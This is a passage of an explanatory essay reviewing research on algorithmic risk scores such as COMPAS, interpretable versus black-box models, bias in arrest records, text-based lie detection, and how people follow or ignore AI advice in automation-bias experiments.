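Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) reports that the regression was right 66.6% of the time with the seven facts, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. It was right about 67% of the time with only age and the number of previous convictions.

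The crowd and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the defendants. Because there were only two possible answers, one of them was right whenever they disagreed. These percentages therefore imply that both were right about 51% of the time and both wrong about 18% of the time, compared with about 11% if their errors had been independent. Even a judge who always knew which of the two to believe would be right about 82% of the time. The defendants whom both got wrong may have behaved in ways that nobody could have predicted from their records.

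Some commentators conclude from these figures that statistical instruments predict no better than ordinary people. This claim matters in American courts because a judge can exclude expert testimony that only tells jurors what they could work out themselves, as *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* explains.

Corrections researchers objected within months. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, pointed out that COMPAS did beat the individual participants by a small but statistically significant margin. They also thought that the design had made the task too easy. Someone had already picked out the relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find them among victim statements, family circumstances and lawyers' arguments. And after every answer the participants learned whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. (A less convincing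 objection was that some participants might have looked up the predictors of crime online to win a $5 bonus.)

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants and 32,250 predictions. They randomly gave or withheld feedback and used four sets of cases with different base rates. The two sets from Broward County show how much the base rate and the feedback mattered:

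| Outcome to predict | Base rate | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Lin and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Rearrest for violence | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

People again performed almost as well as COMPAS on Dressel and Farid's original task. But they did much worse than COMPAS at predicting violent crime, especially without feedback, because they overestimated the risk even though they repeatedly saw the base rate in the instructions.

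But COMPAS's 89% accuracy was no better than predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence. To see whether the scores contained useful information, Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and formulas ranked defendants by risk. This comparison used the LSI-R, an older instrument that covers employment, drinking and other matters as well as criminal history. Some participants saw only five basic facts about each defendant, and others saw ten more.

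The extra facts barely helped the participants, but they improved the formula's ranking. In a south-western state where 9% of people returned to prison, the half whom participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, while a random half would have contained about 50%. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by Lin and colleagues' own logistic regression. A supervision programme with room for half of the 1,954 people in the data would therefore have included about 102 of the roughly 176 who returned if it had used the participants' ratings, 130 with the LSI-R and 141 with the regression. The differences were smaller in a midwestern state with a base rate of 29%, where the shares were 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression.

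So Dressel and Farid's result seems to hold when people are given a short list of relevant facts, the base rate is near one half, and feedback is constant, which are conditions few courtrooms offer. But neither experiment tested judges, and the performance of online workers without feedback doesn't measure what an experienced judge can do.

The dispute leaves the finding about COMPAS and simple formulas untouched. Lin and colleagues' logistic regression used five facts for the Broward defendants and did at least as well as COMPAS on both outcomes. On this evidence, the secrecy of COMPAS protects a product that a published formula could replace without losing accuracy. (In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's highest court nevertheless allowed judges to consider it at sentencing.)

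### Does opacity buy accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to understand, at least when the data come in a table with meaningful columns, like "age" or "number of prior offences". Her example for Broward County is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, this list has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS.

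A computer found those rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases classified wrongly + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for each added rule. At λ = 0.01, a fourth rule is added only if it corrects at least one more case in a hundred. Searching every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm, called CORELS, uses mathematical results to discard most of them without checking them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

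Rudin also argues that understanding how a model works can help people make it more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The large improvements came when the team understood what a model was doing, found faults in the data and corrected them. She contrasts this with a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" printed on the image, which identified the type of machine rather than the patient's condition.

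She argues that a separate explanation of a black box is no substitute for an interpretable model. If a simple explanatory model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it misdescribes the black box in the other 10% of cases, and if it always agreed, the black box would be unnecessary. She therefore suggests forbidding black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

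Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for tables like the ones courts use. A single pixel in a chest scan or a single word such as "not" in a medical note means nothing by itself. The meaning depends on how thousands of pixels or words combine, which a short list of rules can't capture. A hospital could first ask people to turn scans and notes into columns such as "nodule larger than 8 mm", but this takes labour and loses anything they didn't think to record. Complex models learn the useful combinations directly from the scans and notes. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy.

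That reply depends on a broad definition of interpretability. She says its meaning varies by field and includes models that compare new cases with earlier ones. A radiologist might find it useful to see which earlier scans the model matched to a new one, but still couldn't follow the calculation from pixels to diagnosis. Opaque models are probably more accurate on images than models that meet the stricter standard of the three-rule list.

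The evidence on tabular data is closer to Rudin's position, though not uniform. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug-research tasks, where opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists by a limited amount. It also describes work by Bell and colleagues on public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

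The newest comparisons test interpretable models against stronger alternatives, including tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared several of them with an explainable boosting machine on health-survey data. An explainable boosting machine is an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so a doctor can look up how much a patient's age or weight contributed. It scored 0.843 and the best complex model scored 0.844, a smaller difference than the 0.005 the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The interpretable model also made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the best foundation model needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

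The models were equally accurate overall, but their predictions for individuals differed. The interpretable model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based black boxes, but at only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. Some patients would therefore get noticeably different scores depending on which model the clinic bought, and overall accuracy would give the clinic no reason to prefer one over the other.

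Designers are also trying to make complex models more transparent. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a version of a foundation model in which every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes from earlier cases, and users can see the weights. Its accuracy was 82.88% across 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the original. The weights show which earlier cases counted, but the model is still partly a black box because a neural network determines which cases are similar.

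*XNNTab* (2025) introduces another readable neural network, and its results are less favourable to simple models. The network matched XGBoost, a popular black-box method, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. It beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets, which suggests that using one of those models had meant weaker predictions. The size of the difference is uncertain, because researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

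Choosing an interpretable model also takes some work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes such as reoffending, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would perform best. Models built to be especially simple took much longer to train. A county would have to try several methods, but the extra computing would be a small burden compared with a year of wrongly jailing people.

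Vendors of black-box risk scores built from tabular data should therefore have to show that the added complexity improves predictions. They can measure the gain on local cases against a well-built interpretable model, with a margin fixed in advance as the cardiovascular researchers did. Better accuracy cannot justify keeping a formula secret, because hiding it does not improve its predictions.

### What rearrest records measure

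Almost all of these accuracy figures for reoffending come from comparing predictions with police or prison records, which miss many crimes and include some arrests of innocent people. These errors would mostly add noise if they fell evenly on everyone, but arrest rates depend on where police look as well as on what people do. Dressel and Farid note that black people in the United States are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences.

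Take two groups of 1,000 released defendants who behave identically but live under different policing:

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Commit a new offence | 500 | 500 |
| Are arrested again | 400 | 200 |
| Have a high risk score | 400 | 200 |
| Have a high score and are arrested again | 240 | 120 |

In both groups, 60% of the people with a high score are arrested again, so someone validating the score would conclude that it means the same thing for both. Yet twice as many people in the first group get a high score, even though the two groups behave the same way. A score that treated the groups alike would reflect their behaviour more accurately but predict recorded arrests less accurately. Collecting more arrest records would not reveal the problem.

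Policing can also affect the prediction through its inputs, because people in the heavily policed group collect longer records for the same past conduct, and nearly every risk formula counts previous arrests or convictions. This applies to the two-fact formula and the three-rule list as much as to COMPAS. Publishing a formula lets readers see and dispute its use of criminal history, but it does not correct the records themselves.

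The example also bears on the best-known criticism of COMPAS, which comes from the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 analysis of the Broward County scores. *Algorithmic fairness* reports ProPublica's finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been misclassified as higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were misclassified as low risk almost twice as often as Black ones. Holsinger and colleagues reply that a score with the same predictive meaning for two groups must produce different error rates when the groups' rearrest rates differ. In the table, 160 of the 600 people in the first group who are not arrested again have a high score (27%), compared with 80 of 800 in the second (10%).

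They are right about the mathematics, but the mathematics does not explain why the rearrest rates differ, and court records alone cannot separate a real difference in offending from the effects of policing. If the cause is a real difference in offending, the unequal error rates are an unavoidable result of using a score that means the same for everyone. If the cause is policing, as in the example, the unequal error rates reflect an injustice in the data.

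ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score, after adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. Rudin argues that this apparent effect of race could be partly an effect of age, because ProPublica's adjustment assumed a simple relationship between age and the score, and COMPAS does not appear to have one. If the formula were public, anyone could settle the point by reading it. Replacing COMPAS with human judgement would not have removed the disparities, because Dressel and Farid's participants produced them too.

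Police discretion affects some outcomes less than others. Courts record missed hearings themselves, so the main New York results are less affected by it, although a defendant may miss court because he could not get time off work. Arrests for violence depend more on victims' reports than drug arrests do, but they are rare, so there are fewer examples for developing a formula. In one state, Lin and colleagues had to use return to prison as the outcome, which may depend on further official decisions after the arrest.

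Researchers use the same records to evaluate the judges. Suppose a judge discounts a defendant's three drug arrests because she knows how heavily the police patrol his street, and releases him. If officers on that street search him a month later and find cannabis, her decision counts as a mistake and the formula's warning as a success. If a man across town has the same habits but nobody searches him, a prediction that he is low risk counts as correct.

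## Machine lie detection: the classifiers and the people who use them

Researchers who test risk scores on arrest records can rarely be sure which predictions were right. Lie-detection experiments largely avoid this problem. Researchers ask people to write true and false statements, so the researchers know which ones are lies and can test a person, a model, and a person using a model on the same statements. But the lies are artificial, which limits what we can learn about police interviews.

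### Why people miss lies

Most people are little better than chance at telling lies from truths, and police officers are not much better than anyone else. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison on interview transcripts in which untrained judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. One reason is that people look for the wrong signs. Many believe that liars avoid eye contact, and those who hold such beliefs strongly pay less attention to what the speaker says, which is more informative.

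Another reason is that people seldom look for signs at all. According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people normally assume that what they hear is true without considering the alternative. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as a contradiction, an obvious motive to deceive or a warning from someone else. Levine argues that this habit usually leads to correct judgements in ordinary life because lies are fairly rare and a few prolific liars tell many of them.

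In a laboratory where half the statements are lies, the habit of believing most statements looks like a failure. Someone who believes 80% of statements regardless of their content accepts 80% of the truths and catches 20% of the lies, so they are right half the time. If they became more suspicious and believed only 50%, they would accept half the truths and catch half the lies, and still be right half the time. Their main problem is low discrimination ability (d′), which a change in response bias (c) cannot fix.

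People can do better with a method. Loconte and colleagues report accuracy of around 70% for people who use structured interview techniques, scoring systems for transcripts, or a simple rule such as judging how detailed the account is. These methods are transparent, so they are the natural alternative to an opaque classifier. Their main disadvantage is that somebody has to conduct the interview or score the transcript by hand.

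### How a text classifier learns

Researchers build a classifier from statements they know to be true or false. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. In the simplest kind, each word has a weight, and the sum of the weights in a text determines whether the classifier labels it genuine or deceptive. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) used a classifier of this kind on 1,600 hotel reviews, half from TripAdvisor and half invented by paid online workers. It correctly labelled about 87% of the reviews not used in training.

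Von Schenk and colleagues built their lie detector on BERT, a language model that turns a whole statement into numbers that depend on how the words combine, rather than checking it against a list of words. Further training enables the model to use those numbers to classify the statement as "true" or "false".

A flexible model can partly memorise its training examples, so a fair test needs statements that were not among them. Von Schenk and colleagues divided their 1,536 statements into five equal parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested the model on every part, and it was right 66.9% of the time.

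Such a test shows how a model would perform on new statements of the same kind, but not on other kinds. According to Loconte and colleagues, accuracy ranges from 60% to 90% across studies, and models generalise poorly from one domain to another. The hotel reviews suggest why. Lai and Tan note that the invented reviews are less specific about how spaces are laid out, presumably because their writers had never seen the rooms. But a driver who lies about who caused a crash was at the junction and can describe it. The real and invented reviews also came from different groups of people, so the model may have partly learned to tell TripAdvisor users from paid workers.

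Von Schenk and colleagues were more careful about this. They had 768 people each write one true and one false statement about a weekend plan, and the false plan was one that another participant had really made. A classifier therefore couldn't use the writer or the topic to tell which statements were false, which may be one reason the model was 20 points less accurate than the one for hotel reviews. However, everyone wrote the true statement first, so the classifier could have picked up signs that a text was the writer's second, such as tiredness, rather than signs of lying.

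Some recent models can attempt the task without any labelled examples. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave GPT-4 written instructions and 132 transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is honest. GPT-4 identified the honest contestant in 56.1% of the transcripts, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The base version of GPT-4 scored 46.9%, so the result depends on how researchers set up the task as well as the model. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

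Models also did well in a 2025 comparison described by Loconte and colleagues. On the interview transcripts that untrained judges and experts found so difficult, the models reached 69.4% accuracy using features taken from psychological theory and 77.3% using features found in the data. A model with theory-based features would be easier to defend in court, but in this comparison it was about eight percentage points less accurate.

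### Accusations with and without a model

Von Schenk and colleagues then recruited 2,040 other people to judge one statement each and paid a £0.50 bonus for a correct answer. They assigned 510 to each of four conditions. The baseline group worked without a model. The forced group always received the model's prediction. People in the choice group could buy the prediction for £0.05. People in the blocked group had the same offer, but those who accepted it got a refund and no prediction.

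Each group of participants judged 255 true statements and 255 lies, so the paper's percentages convert into counts of people rightly and wrongly accused.

| Who decides | Accusations | Liars accused | Honest people accused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline group | 98 | 40 | 58 | 46.5% |
| Blocked group | 118 | 55 | 63 | 48.4% |
| Choice group | 162 | 83 | 79 | 50.8% |
| Forced group | 155 | 94 | 61 | 56.5% |
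| Model alone | 326 | 206 | 120 | 66.9% |

People who always received advice caught more than twice as many liars as the baseline group, and they accused almost the same number of honest people. For this group the model was a clear improvement. The choice group also caught more liars but accused 21 more honest people than the baseline group did. (The difference in accuracy between the forced and choice groups could still be partly chance.)

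Only 31% of the choice group bought the prediction. These people accused the author in 85% of cases when the prediction was "lie" and 6% when it was "truth". In the forced group, the figures were 40% and 13%. The blocked group was included to test whether people who buy a lie detector are simply more eager to accuse. In that group, those who asked for the prediction and didn't get it made accusations in 28% of cases, compared with 21% for those who didn't ask, a difference that could be due to chance.

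The forced group's figures make sense if 31% of its members used the advice as the buyers did, while the other 69% ignored it and accused about 20% of authors, as the people who declined to buy did. A group with that mix would accuse in 40% of cases when the prediction was "lie" and 15% when it was "truth", very close to the observed rates. Von Schenk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the overall accusation rate.

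Some people rely on the model for nearly everything and others for nothing, so the average, which suggests moderate reliance, may not describe any actual participant. The formula for team accuracy would still give the right total for the group, but a police force that wanted to improve that total would need to know which officers rely on the model and which ignore it. Training that encourages trust might help officers who ignore a good aid but make no difference to those who already accept almost every prediction, including the wrong ones.

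Nobody told the participants how accurate the model was. Those who thought it was better than themselves or the average person were more likely to ask for its prediction, and those who expected many false accusations were less likely to. How guilty they would feel about a wrong accusation had no measurable effect on whether they asked. This is some evidence against the idea that people want a lie detector mainly so they can blame it, although participants had little reason to feel guilty because only a stranger's small bonus was at stake.

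### When few people lie

The model was more accurate than the participants overall because it caught 80.8% of the lies. It recognised 52.9% of the true statements, fewer than the baseline group's 77%. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the model's advantage on lies outweighed its disadvantage on truths, but the advantage would not be enough if lies were rare.

If 50 of 1,000 people at a checkpoint lied, and all error rates were the same as in the experiment, the results would be as follows.

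| Who decides | Liars accused (of 50) | Honest people accused (of 950) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who believes everybody | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| People alone | 8 | 216 | 74% |
| People who always receive advice | 18 | 227 | 74% |
| Model alone | 40 | 447 | 54% |

The model flags 487 people, and only about one in twelve of them is lying. Full deference to the model was the most accurate policy in the laboratory, so people who ignored most of its warnings would look over-cautious there. At the checkpoint, full deference is the least accurate policy in the table. Finding under-reliance in an experiment with 50% lies therefore does not show that border guards should trust the machine more.

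People who knew that lies were rare would probably accuse fewer travellers than the table assumes, and a model's operators can raise its cut-off. But the model would have to improve enough to wrongly flag only about 4% of honest people, instead of 47%, for half of its flags to be right while it still caught 40 of the 50 liars.

The harm also depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to one more question, 447 honest travellers lose a minute each, and a guard can concentrate on a group with 8% liars instead of 5%. If it leads to detention, the policy is indefensible. Screening everyone at a border, which the European Union's iBorderCtrl pilot explored, is the hardest case for a lie detector because most travellers are telling the truth. A detective who already has evidence against a suspect starts from a much higher base rate of lying.

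### Letting people correct the model

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) tested an obvious way to protect honest people, which is to let a human overrule the machine. (Bennett Kleinberg is not the Kleinberg of the New York bail simulation.) They used true and false answers about people's plans, 1,640 in all according to the published version, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021). The model alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it completely. Participants who could only adjust the model's judgement within a fixed limit did not improve on it either. Kleinberg and Verschuere suspect that accuracy fell because participants tended to assume honesty.

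Their result is worse than von Schenk and colleagues', whose forced group kept about half of the model's advantage over people alone. Both experiments used statements about future plans and models of similar accuracy, so those features cannot explain the difference. In both, however, people with the final say did worse than the model would have done alone.

People might use advice better if they knew how accurate it was. Loconte and colleagues asked 373 participants to rate ten statements each, about operations, car accidents and missed deadlines at work, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly the truth). Next to each statement was a rating on the same scale, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had made up these ratings to be right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other, and they told each group the figure for its ratings.

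With the 89% model, participants' own ratings had an AUC of 0.76, while the model's ratings had an AUC of 0.90. Participants made the model's ratings worse even though they knew it was very good. With the 54% model, the AUC was 0.57 for participants and 0.54 for the model, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who thought they were better than the AI moved further from its ratings. The experiment shows how much of the model's accuracy participants lost, but not how much they gained from the model, because it had no group without advice.

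The paper's title refers to another finding, that participants' ratings differed more from the model's the more confident it was that a statement was a lie. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations, perhaps because a false accusation has bad social consequences.

But the scale could produce this pattern by itself. When the model's rating is −45, a participant can move only 5 points towards "lie" but 95 towards "truth". Even random answers would be further from confident ratings than from hesitant ones. The participant's slider also started at 0, so anyone who moved it only a little would end up far from a confident rating. The averages for the 89% model's accusations show what participants did.

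| Model's rating (approximate) | Participants' average rating | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | +3 | 8 |
| −15 | −3 | 12 |
| −25 | −10 | 15 |
| −35 | −10 | 25 |
| −45 | −19 | 26 |

The distance does grow, but participants also became more convinced that the statement was a lie as the model's confidence rose. It is odd to call this rejection. A simple rule fits the data well:

participant's rating ≈ 7 + w × model's rating

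With w at 0.56 for the 89% model and 0.37 for the 54% model, the rule comes within 5 points of the average rating at every level of confidence, for both accusations and predictions of honesty. Someone who follows this rule gives a confident accusation the same weight as a hesitant one. The constant 7 is a slight lean towards belief, as truth-default theory would predict. It explains why participants moved further from accusations than from predictions of honesty. For the 89% model, the rule gives a rating of about −18 when the model gives −45, a difference of 27 points, and about 32 when the model gives +45, a difference of 13.

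So the experiment does not establish that people especially resist confident accusations. That would require evidence that the weight w falls as the model becomes more confident. There may be a hint of this with the weaker model, whose most confident accusations did not produce lower ratings than its merely confident ones. Loconte and colleagues also report that the model's accuracy changed the effect of its confidence, but this result disappeared when they restored the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

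However, the scale cannot explain the fall in AUC. If every participant had only moved each rating part of the way towards the same point, the order of the statements and the AUC would have stayed the same. Participants must also have reordered the statements using their own impressions, which were on average worse than the model's ratings.

### What users know about the model

Lai and Tan's hotel-review study tested several ways of presenting a model's advice. About 80 online workers per condition judged 20 reviews each. The "heatmap" in the table shades the ten words with the largest weights in the model, darkest for the most important. In the "similar reviews" condition, participants saw the genuine review and the invented review from the training data that were most similar to the one they were judging.

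| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Model's prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

Explanations without a prediction helped only slightly, and even this small gain may have depended on the training examples. One participant noticed that "my" and "I" were common in the deceptive example and looked for them in the other reviews.

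Adding the heatmap to a prediction raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Almost all of this improvement could have come from participants following the model more often, so it probably isn't evidence that people do better when they can see inside the model. Participants with the heatmap agreed with the model on 78.7% of the reviews. If they had followed it at that rate but chosen at random which predictions to follow, they would have been right about 71% of the time. They were actually right 72.5% of the time, so very little of the improvement requires any ability to spot the model's mistakes.

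Lai and Tan also shaded random words instead of the important ones. Participants followed the model 73.4% of the time, less than with the real heatmap but significantly more than with the prediction alone. The meaningless explanation made them more willing to accept advice, which in signal-detection terms means it lowered c. This helped because the model was far better than the participants, but the same shading on a bad model's predictions would have increased over-reliance.

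Statements about accuracy had a similar effect. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the model was right about 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. Even the 50% claim, which describes a model no better than chance, made people follow it more than no claim at all. The effect went away when the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". Many people apparently took any percentage as a sign of quality until the researchers explained it.

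Bhattacharya and colleagues found that telling people about a poor aid's record can protect them from its mistakes. Their 545 participants each read five game-show transcripts. For each transcript, they guessed which contestant was honest, then saw GPT-4's guess and could switch to it. The researchers had chosen the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three of the five. Half of the participants learned how many it had got right before they made their final choice.

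| GPT-4's accuracy on the five transcripts | Change in participants' accuracy, score hidden | Change, score known |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5 points | 0 |
| 40% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | +10 points | +10 points |

Only the loss of 5 points and the two gains of 10 points were statistically significant. When people didn't know GPT-4's score, they expected it to get about three of the five right, whatever its real score, and they switched to its guess on 22% to 25% of the transcripts in all three conditions. When they knew the score, they switched on 14% of the transcripts with the worst advice and 23% with the best.

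These results seem to contradict Lai and Tan's finding that a claim of 50% accuracy increased trust, but the wording may explain the difference. Bhattacharya and colleagues gave participants the percentage and also told them that the AI had been right "in one of the five sets", which is close to the "5 out of 10" wording that removed the effect in the hotel study. Their figure also described the same transcripts that participants were judging, which made it far more useful than an average over other cases. A police officer would never have such a figure, because calculating it requires already knowing who lied.

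Before they received any advice, the two groups of participants who saw the 20% aid were right on only about 28% of their guesses about its transcripts, which is below chance. People apparently misjudged the same transcripts that GPT-4 did, another example of shared errors. But each level of accuracy had only five transcripts, so one or two unusual ones could have produced this result.

In this experiment, the participants with the 20% aid avoided the loss. They knew GPT-4's record but learned nothing about how it reached its guesses. If this holds elsewhere, some of the harm that people blame on opacity comes from not knowing how often a model is right, and a local test could fix that without explaining how the model works.

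Timing may matter as well. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2024), summarised by Bhattacharya and colleagues, people watched videos of contestants in the game show *Golden Balls*, and an algorithm flagged contestants who were likely to cooperate with their partner or betray them. The flags helped viewers more when they appeared before the video than after it. People may be reluctant to change their minds once they have formed an opinion, which could partly explain why participants switched so rarely in the *To Tell the Truth* experiment. But in a police interview, an officer who sees "probably lying" before the suspect speaks could read ordinary nervousness as guilt, and would no longer have an independent opinion to compare with the model's output.

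### From laboratory lies to real suspects

Suchotzki and Gamer (2024), in *Detecting deception with artificial intelligence*, criticise this line of research for its weak theory, poor training data and opaque models. They call the theory weak because nobody has found a sign that reliably accompanies lying and nothing else. Without an account of why lies should differ from truths in a given situation, researchers cannot predict where a classifier will keep working. If models learn the peculiarities of each dataset, that would explain why they transfer poorly between domains.

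Their concern about training data is hard to address because a classifier must be trained on statements known to be honest or deceptive. Researchers can get these by telling people to lie, but such lies may not resemble those told in real investigations, where the truth is often uncertain even after a verdict.

Opacity makes both problems harder to notice. If a classifier gives no reasons, an investigator can't tell whether it reacted to something relevant or to a habit of speech, and a suspect can't answer the accusation. Still, a readable model would not solve the other two problems. Lai and Tan's word weights are about as transparent as a text classifier can be, and a detective who read them would see that the model had learned about hotels. She would know not to use it on a burglary suspect, but she still wouldn't have a model that worked.

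The lies in these experiments also differ from a suspect's lies in ways that could change the results in either direction. Von Schenk and colleagues offered people £2 for a convincing false statement. A suspect who faces prison has much more reason to prepare a story, perhaps with a lawyer's help. Fear could make a guilty suspect's lies easier to detect, but an innocent suspect is frightened too, so a classifier that had learned signs of stress might accuse both. Real suspects could also ask a chatbot to rewrite their statements, and none of these experiments gave liars that option.

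Some lies can't be detected from the wording alone. Lai and Tan point out that a dishonest reviewer could copy a genuine review word for word, and the copy would be deceptive. Similarly, a burglar could describe a real dinner at his sister's house accurately and in detail but move it from Tuesday to Wednesday. A classifier that reads only the statement couldn't detect this, but a detective could phone the restaurant that delivered the food. Participants in the experiments couldn't check facts or ask questions, so the results probably understate what an investigator can add to a model.

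Testing a classifier on real cases would avoid the artificial lies but bring back the problem of unreliable records. If VeriPol flagged an honest complainant and she withdrew her report under repeated questioning, the flag would be recorded as a success.

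## Experiments on following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Real investigations often leave it unclear who was lying. They also make it hard to study how people react when an aid fails, because a good aid seldom fails. If an aid is wrong in one case in a hundred and each participant judges 40 cases, about two thirds of the participants will never see an error. Researchers therefore choose cases with known answers, write the advice themselves, make it wrong for some of the cases, present it as the output of an AI, and count how often people follow it.

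How often people follow wrong advice needs to be compared with how often they would have given the same answer without it. Some experiments record an answer before showing the advice, or include a group that gets no advice. Others only compare cases with right advice to cases with wrong advice, which mixes the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice.

### From cockpits to mammograms

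Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to certain readings. Some also had a computer that announced these readings and recommended what to do. The students knew that the computer was usually right and the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce a reading, students with the computer responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

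Opacity can't explain much of this, because the students could see from the gauges that the computer was wrong without knowing how it worked.

Doctors rarely have a gauge that is always right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. (According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the 11 least experienced had been reading mammograms for five months on average.)

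These numbers are alarming, but Dratsch and colleagues do not report how well the same radiologists rate mammograms without suggestions. If the least experienced would have been right 60% of the time alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by 20. If they would have been right 40% of the time, wrong suggestions lowered it by 20 points and right ones raised it by 40.

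In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false markings, but in only 7 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group apparently had only three readers, so the pattern could depend heavily on individual readers.

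### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can write a fluent case for the wrong diagnosis, which might be harder to resist than a single number such as a BI-RADS suggestion. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of this with ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All the physicians had some training in AI and could consult the model or ignore it. The model's advice was error-free on all six cases for one group and contained deliberate errors on three of the six for the other.

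According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians who received advice containing errors scored 73.3%, and those who received error-free advice scored 84.9%. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the first group lost about 23 points on each of them. The newsletter wrongly calls the result a reduction "from AI exposure", since both groups had the AI. The trial compares faulty advice with perfect advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. It also doesn't show that AI training fails to protect people, because it had no untrained group.

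The choice of outcome also affects how much over-reliance an experiment detects. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents in breast imaging saw wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed what they would do for the patient to fit the wrong estimate. An experiment that scored only the category would have counted these cases as successes.

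All of these experiments required participants to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%.

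Later experiments added money. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These are the results of the third, with the wrong answers found by subtraction:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
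| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

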